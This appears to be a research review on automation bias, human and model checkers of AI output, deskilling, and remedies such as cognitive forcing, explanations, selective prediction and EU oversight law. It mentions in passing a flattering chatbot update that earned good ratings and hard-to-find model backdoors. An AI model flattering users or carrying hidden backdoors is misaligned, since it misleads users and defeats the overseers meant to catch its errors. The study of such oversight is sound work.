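The widest test so far supports the suspicion that people correct fewer of a machine's errors when it helps them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight data sets and resembled the work of supervising AI, such as judging whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. At least three people answered each question without AI help, and at least three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

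Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. In the first kind of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Divided question (Gemini) |
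|---|---|---|
| Correction rate without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Correction rate with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy with help (62.5% without) | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. By the formula for team accuracy, the first kind of help breaks even when the model is right 69% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65% of the time. The second kind breaks even at 56%, and Gemini was right about 63%. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss that staff had become much worse at catching the machine's errors.

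Accuracy also fell on safety questions. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided questions. Offering alternatives did not help much. In the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they may have found the reasons given for it persuasive or been drawn to the same mistake.

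Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also judged whether the model was right from its answers in separate runs, which could differ from the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web in those runs but not while helping people. They chose tasks that models often got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in many jobs. Still, the face-matching experiment, in which researchers controlled the labels volunteers saw, showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

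### A second model as the checker

A company might replace the human checker with a second model, which costs less and does not get tired. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors, φ, is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same questions. Shi's group measured 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

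If the first model and the checker each err on a share *e* of the questions, then

**correction rate = (1 − e) × (1 − φ)**

With *e* at 35%, close to the rates in the study, the formula gives the following results.

| Checker | Error correlation (φ) | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| One whose errors are unrelated to the model's | 0 | 65% |
| People without help | 0.41 | 38% |
| A second model | 0.60 | 26% |

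A checker can therefore be right on 65% of all questions and still miss three-quarters of the first model's errors. In the study itself, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets, although they were slightly less accurate overall. But people who had AI help corrected only 21% or 22% of the model's errors, no better than the second model in this calculation. The human figures are for groups of three, so one person would probably do worse.

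Whether a person and a model gain by working together depends on the pattern of their errors as well as their accuracy, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also shows mathematically. On several forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet the paper's conditions for a gain.

A second model may still be a better checker than people who have stopped reading. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, a classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands, while the human testers let most of them through. Those commands were obviously dangerous, whereas Shi's questions were hard even for attentive people.

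Models can also defer to a tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations check code for security flaws, with notes written like the output of a conventional analysis tool. Some notes falsely reported that a missing safety check was present. These lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Other notes falsely reported that a check was missing. The models disputed these far more often, and their accuracy never fell significantly. Radiologists similarly missed more cancers when an AI system failed to mark them. The size of the effect varied between models, and the study covered only isolated C and C++ functions, but it suggests that a model used as a checker may be least careful when another tool reports no problem.

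### When people with AI beat the better of the two

Two large reviews compared people working with AI against people alone, and against either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Both reviews use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

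| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People therefore usually do better with AI help than alone, but the combination tends to do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The second finding was less certain in 2025 because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 review had found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 review found a loss again, but its estimate shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits.

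The average in the 2024 review combines two opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez describes, the combination also did worse than the AI alone. The doctors' median score on diagnostic cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

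The type of task mattered too. The 2024 review found a loss when people chose between options (−0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as text or an image (+0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The 2026 review found better results when they divided the work, but this finding is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

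An organisation can't safely remove the weaker partner based on these results alone, because it would need to know which one is better on its own cases. Many hospitals that bought the sepsis model had no such evidence. The reviews also measure average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare fatal errors or attacks that target only the machine.

### Important differences between the cases

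Over-reliance is the main human fault in seven of the eight cases, and under-reliance in the sepsis case. Experiments that plant wrong advice can make over-reliance look like the only danger, because under-reliance appears when the advice is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. If a machine is right 95% of the time, a one-point drop in the user's accuracy when it is right lowers overall accuracy as much as a 19-point drop when it is wrong. A little under-reliance can therefore cancel the benefit of a large improvement in the correction rate.

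How well past performance predicts future risk depends on what causes the errors. A record of accidents, such as the sepsis model's misses, is a reasonable guide to later accidents as long as conditions stay the same, but not to attacks. When training pressure causes the errors, as in the flattering chatbot, checking for them is less reliable because the errors most likely to survive are those that people enjoy or fail to notice.

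The people who could check the machine often had little to lose from its mistakes. Steven Schwartz was an exception, since he chose ChatGPT, could have looked up the cases in minutes, and paid part of the penalty. Angela Lipps went to jail although she hadn't chosen the software that led police to her and had no chance to correct its mistake before her arrest. Patients and pedestrians are in a similar position. Flattering chatbots are an intermediate case, because the user chooses the chatbot but the other person in a quarrel does not.

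Some errors are visible in a single output, while others appear only across many. Anyone can find out that a court case does not exist, but a doctor who sees alarms one patient at a time cannot judge how well the alarm works across a hospital. Sánchez cites an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a proxy for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking one patient's score, however carefully, would not have revealed the problem. KataGo's weakness and a model's backdoor are even harder to find, because thousands of ordinary cases may never trigger them.

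### How organisations weaken the check

Safety engineers have long treated human error as a symptom of how an organisation designs the work. Shi and colleagues apply this view to AI and argue that keeping a person involved does not guarantee good judgement.

Workload is the simplest cause of incomplete checking. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to write a report, or six to check one that a model has drafted. Using the model raises output from six reports an hour to ten. If the manager expects fifteen, the clerk has four minutes for a check that takes six and must skip part of it. The manager sees higher output, and the clerk is answerable for any errors.

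Targets can discourage checking even when there is time for it. Managers usually count finished work, so an employee who stops to question the machine immediately looks slow, while the errors a hurried colleague misses may never be discovered. Uber's one-person crews put more cars on the road and OpenAI's flattering update earned good ratings, but neither the number of cars nor the ratings reflected the added risk.

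Buyers also seldom measure what they need to know. Hospitals could have learned from an independent test how accurate the sepsis model was, but not how their staff would respond to it. To find the correction rate, a hospital must record what its own staff do when the machine is wrong. Large trials do not provide this information, because researchers usually design them to detect benefits and seldom harm, as Sánchez notes.

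Better management would not remove the underlying tendency. The volunteers who matched faces had no time limit, no targets and no manager, but the labels still swayed them. They made errors much less often than the testers who approved dangerous commands, but the tasks were too different to show how much of that gap was due to working conditions.

### Whether dependence grows with time

Habits can change within a single session. Anthropic's testers got worse at blocking dangerous commands as they handled more requests, while programmers looking for hidden defects in AI-written code improved after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Dependence may therefore grow mainly when people do not learn about the errors they miss, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

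Loss of skill is harder to study because it shows only when the machine is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps, or growths in the bowel, in late 2021. Doctors then worked with or without the AI depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

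The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes a similar caution from Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

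In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that such results may show "skill reallocation" rather than a simple loss of skill. Doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. The study did not measure whether they did. In a published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

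A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
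| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last columns could be due to chance, but the results do not rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors had gained nothing from the AI while using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

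The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so the Polish result, if real, may reflect a change in attention more than lost ability. Neither study covers doctors who learn with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

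## Which remedies have been tested and what they achieved

Most remedies researchers have tested are meant to raise the correction rate. Simply distrusting the machine would also raise that rate, so a useful trial has to measure how well people do both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

### Training

Many employers respond to automation bias by teaching staff about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In summer 2025 each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations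 with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

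The course did not make the doctors immune. It may still have helped them, but the trial can't show this because it included no untrained doctors for comparison.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so the result may not be automation bias. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the same wrong recommendations but crediting them to a colleague. If that group's scores fell just as far, the doctors' attitude to machines would not be the cause. The face-matching experiment gives the objection some support, since labels credited to people swayed volunteers almost as much as those credited to a computer.

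Patients are harmed whether doctors trust machines too much or accept any plausible diagnosis, but the two problems call for different training. Lessons about the failings of AI might help with the first, while the second requires practice in checking a diagnosis against the evidence. Feedback may also teach more than instruction, since it seemed to help the programmers who looked for hidden defects, while short videos did little for radiologists.

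### Warning signals

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful answers, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

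Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

The average also doesn't show what happens when the light is wrong. A green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor corrects 30% of the chatbot's errors when there is no light, 60% when the light is red and 15% when it is green.

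| Share of the chatbot's errors that the signal marks red | Doctor's correction rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 56% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 33% (break-even) | 30% |
| 10% | 20% |

The trial probably favoured the signal, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Different models' errors are correlated, so the three other models may well share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, but there is no particular reason to expect them to share one that a person planted. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would be harder and more realistic.

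### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's should find it harder to drift towards the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

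When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time and identified the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. That is a large improvement, but people with no AI identified the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the suggestion works better than simply having to wait for it.

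Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. The formula for team accuracy implies that participants' accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on meals where it was wrong. Forcing is therefore most useful where the machine's errors do much more harm than its successes do good.

People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The average differences in liking and trust between designs were small enough to be due to chance, though. A company that chooses between designs by user ratings may still pick the one that protects users least, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering update. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only participants who enjoy mental effort clearly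 benefited from forcing.

Recent trials with doctors do not clearly show whether it is better to make a diagnosis before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. Some participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

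Seeing the AI's answer first seemed to make people more deferential. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the AI's answer first, which could be chance, and 19 points higher among doctors who saw it first and also got a written explanation. But the measure is crude for the doctors, whose first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would get both of two difficult cases wrong 78% of the time and might be counted as deferential.

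*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. This claim is stronger than the accuracy figures support.

In another trial, doctors did slightly better when they saw the AI's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors work on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own analysis first, and 85% when the AI went first. The gap between the two orders could be chance, but the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is harder to attribute to chance.

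The AI alone scored close to 90% in that trial, so deferring to it usually helped. The better order therefore depends on how accurate the system is on the cases being judged.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses can influence the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. When the AI agrees with a doctor who went first, it may therefore just be repeating the doctor's diagnoses. Developers can prevent this influence by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

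### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong. It used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. The AI was roughly as accurate as they were, so both had something to contribute.

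On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. The researchers had first adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match its real accuracy.

Explanations added nothing measurable to this. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to be right when the AI was right and more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better. Presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low led people to follow doubtful answers less often, but did not improve their overall accuracy.

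Explanations in fluent prose may sway people most. Xu and colleagues measured how four kinds of AI output changed lay people's accuracy at telling melanoma from moles. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 images.

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
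| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best average because it made people defer more to an AI that was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it is the better choice only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. People found the explanation persuasive even when dermatologists had rated it as poor.

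Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with the prediction alone, but the differences between formats could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the doctors were right so rarely without help that they had little accuracy to lose. Medical students deferred more than the doctors on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

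Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do help. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they would gain. To test this, they varied the effort and the gain in a task where people and a simulated AI looked for the exit of a maze. A maze suits explanations because anyone can check whether a proposed route crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

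A simple version of the trade-off is that checking pays if

**e × d × L > c**

Here *e* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss to the person checking from an uncaught error, and *c* is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals 80% of errors, and each uncaught error leads to an hour of rework. Checking is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. A person has good reason to spend one minute tracing a route but not ten minutes solving the maze again.

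An explanation helps when it makes checking the answer easier than redoing the task. A link to the full text of a court decision does this, unlike a chatbot's summary of the decision. Highlighting a sentence in a review doesn't, because the reader must still read the rest to find out whether the sentence is representative. Saying that a mole has an irregular border doesn't help a reader who doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be.

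The inequality also explains why people sometimes skip quick checks. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check is worth less than half a minute. If the error harms somebody else, as it harmed Angela Lipps when police arrested her, *L* may be close to zero for the person who could have checked.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A system could instead use *selective prediction*, showing its answer only when that answer is likely to be right and leaving the other cases to people. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation. They assume that when the system gives no answer, people decide as well as they would have without it.

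Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read cases of patients with severe breathing trouble and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. The table covers decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few on which it was correct, which the researchers included to imitate an imperfect system.

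| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Undertreatment can be the more dangerous error in such patients, so the gain in accuracy makes withholding predictions look safer than it is.

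Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatments only two percentage points more often than with no AI, while the others missed them 13 points more often. Experience may teach clinicians what it means when a tool gives no advice. But the experienced group was also older and included more fully qualified doctors, and the researchers had not designed the study to compare the two groups.

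The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to decide what to withhold. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong, which is difficult. Language models have learned from scoring that rewards guessing, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for these models than for older predictive ones. A classifier that has learned a shortcut may be most confident when the shortcut misleads it. In each of Bansal's two review tasks, seven of the AI's eight errors were among its less confident answers, but a rule that withheld only those answers would have missed the eighth.

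Passing only uncertain cases to people can make better use of their time. The Swedish screening trial similarly saved radiologists' time by giving most lower-risk mammograms a single reader. A person who sees mostly doubtful cases also finds errors more often, which gives them more reason to stay alert than someone who approves a thousand harmless requests. But the machine's confident mistakes may go unchecked. The Swedish trial avoided this by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

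A system may also be uncertain about some groups of people more often than others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this problem in lending and in predictions of reoffending. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

**H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is 0 when the model gives an outcome a probability of 0% or 100%, and 1 when it gives 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, a bank would refer every applicant whose predicted chance of default was between about 32% and 68% to a loan officer. If the model had been trained on few borrowers from an ethnic group, more of that group's applicants would probably fall in this range. They would wait longer, and their loans would depend more on the individual officer. Applying the same rule to everyone could then be unlawful discrimination in the UK.

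Sargeant and colleagues argue that showing the prediction with a yellow warning flag is legally safer than withholding it. They acknowledge that flags may not improve decisions. Some groups would also be flagged more often than others, and the flags are useful only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and override, reverse or disregard it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. That is hard to achieve with a warning or a course alone, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed.

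The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. When both people compare the same pair of photographs, a likeness that misleads one can also mislead the other, so the second check adds less protection than it seems to.

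None of these duties applies yet, so there is no evidence of what Article 14 achieves. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. They will apply to systems built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

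Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring people to oversee those algorithms can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies with this requirement and compared them with research on how people perform the role. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, but the policies still make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would instead require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it.

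Only the driver faced criminal charges after the Tempe crash, which fits the last step well. Sargeant and colleagues share part of Green's concern, writing that if human review does not protect people, the laws that depend on it may also be inadequate.

Defenders of oversight rules reply that poor oversight is a reason to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues agree, citing Green, that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. But they argue that developers can't test every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, so somebody has to judge its actions while it is running. They blame the failures largely on developers and employers, who leave nearly all the work to users. Among other measures, they recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help users catch up on what an agent is doing, staff rotation, and practice that preserves skills. They make the case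 for these measures in a position paper but don't show how well the measures work.

The rules are still useful even if Green is right. Without them, an organisation could give nobody the authority to overrule the machine, and a person with a good alibi or an unusual illness would have no one to tell. But telling an overseer helps only if the overseer listens, and Robert Dillon says the detective who phoned him did not.

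Much of the disagreement is about who must prove whether human review works. Under Green's proposal, an agency could not count human review as a safeguard until it had shown that the review worked. European regulators could move towards this standard by asking for measurements when they judge whether oversight is "effective". A company can plant known errors in its employees' work and record how many they catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. An organisation whose staff miss most of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would need another protection, such as limits on what the system can access.
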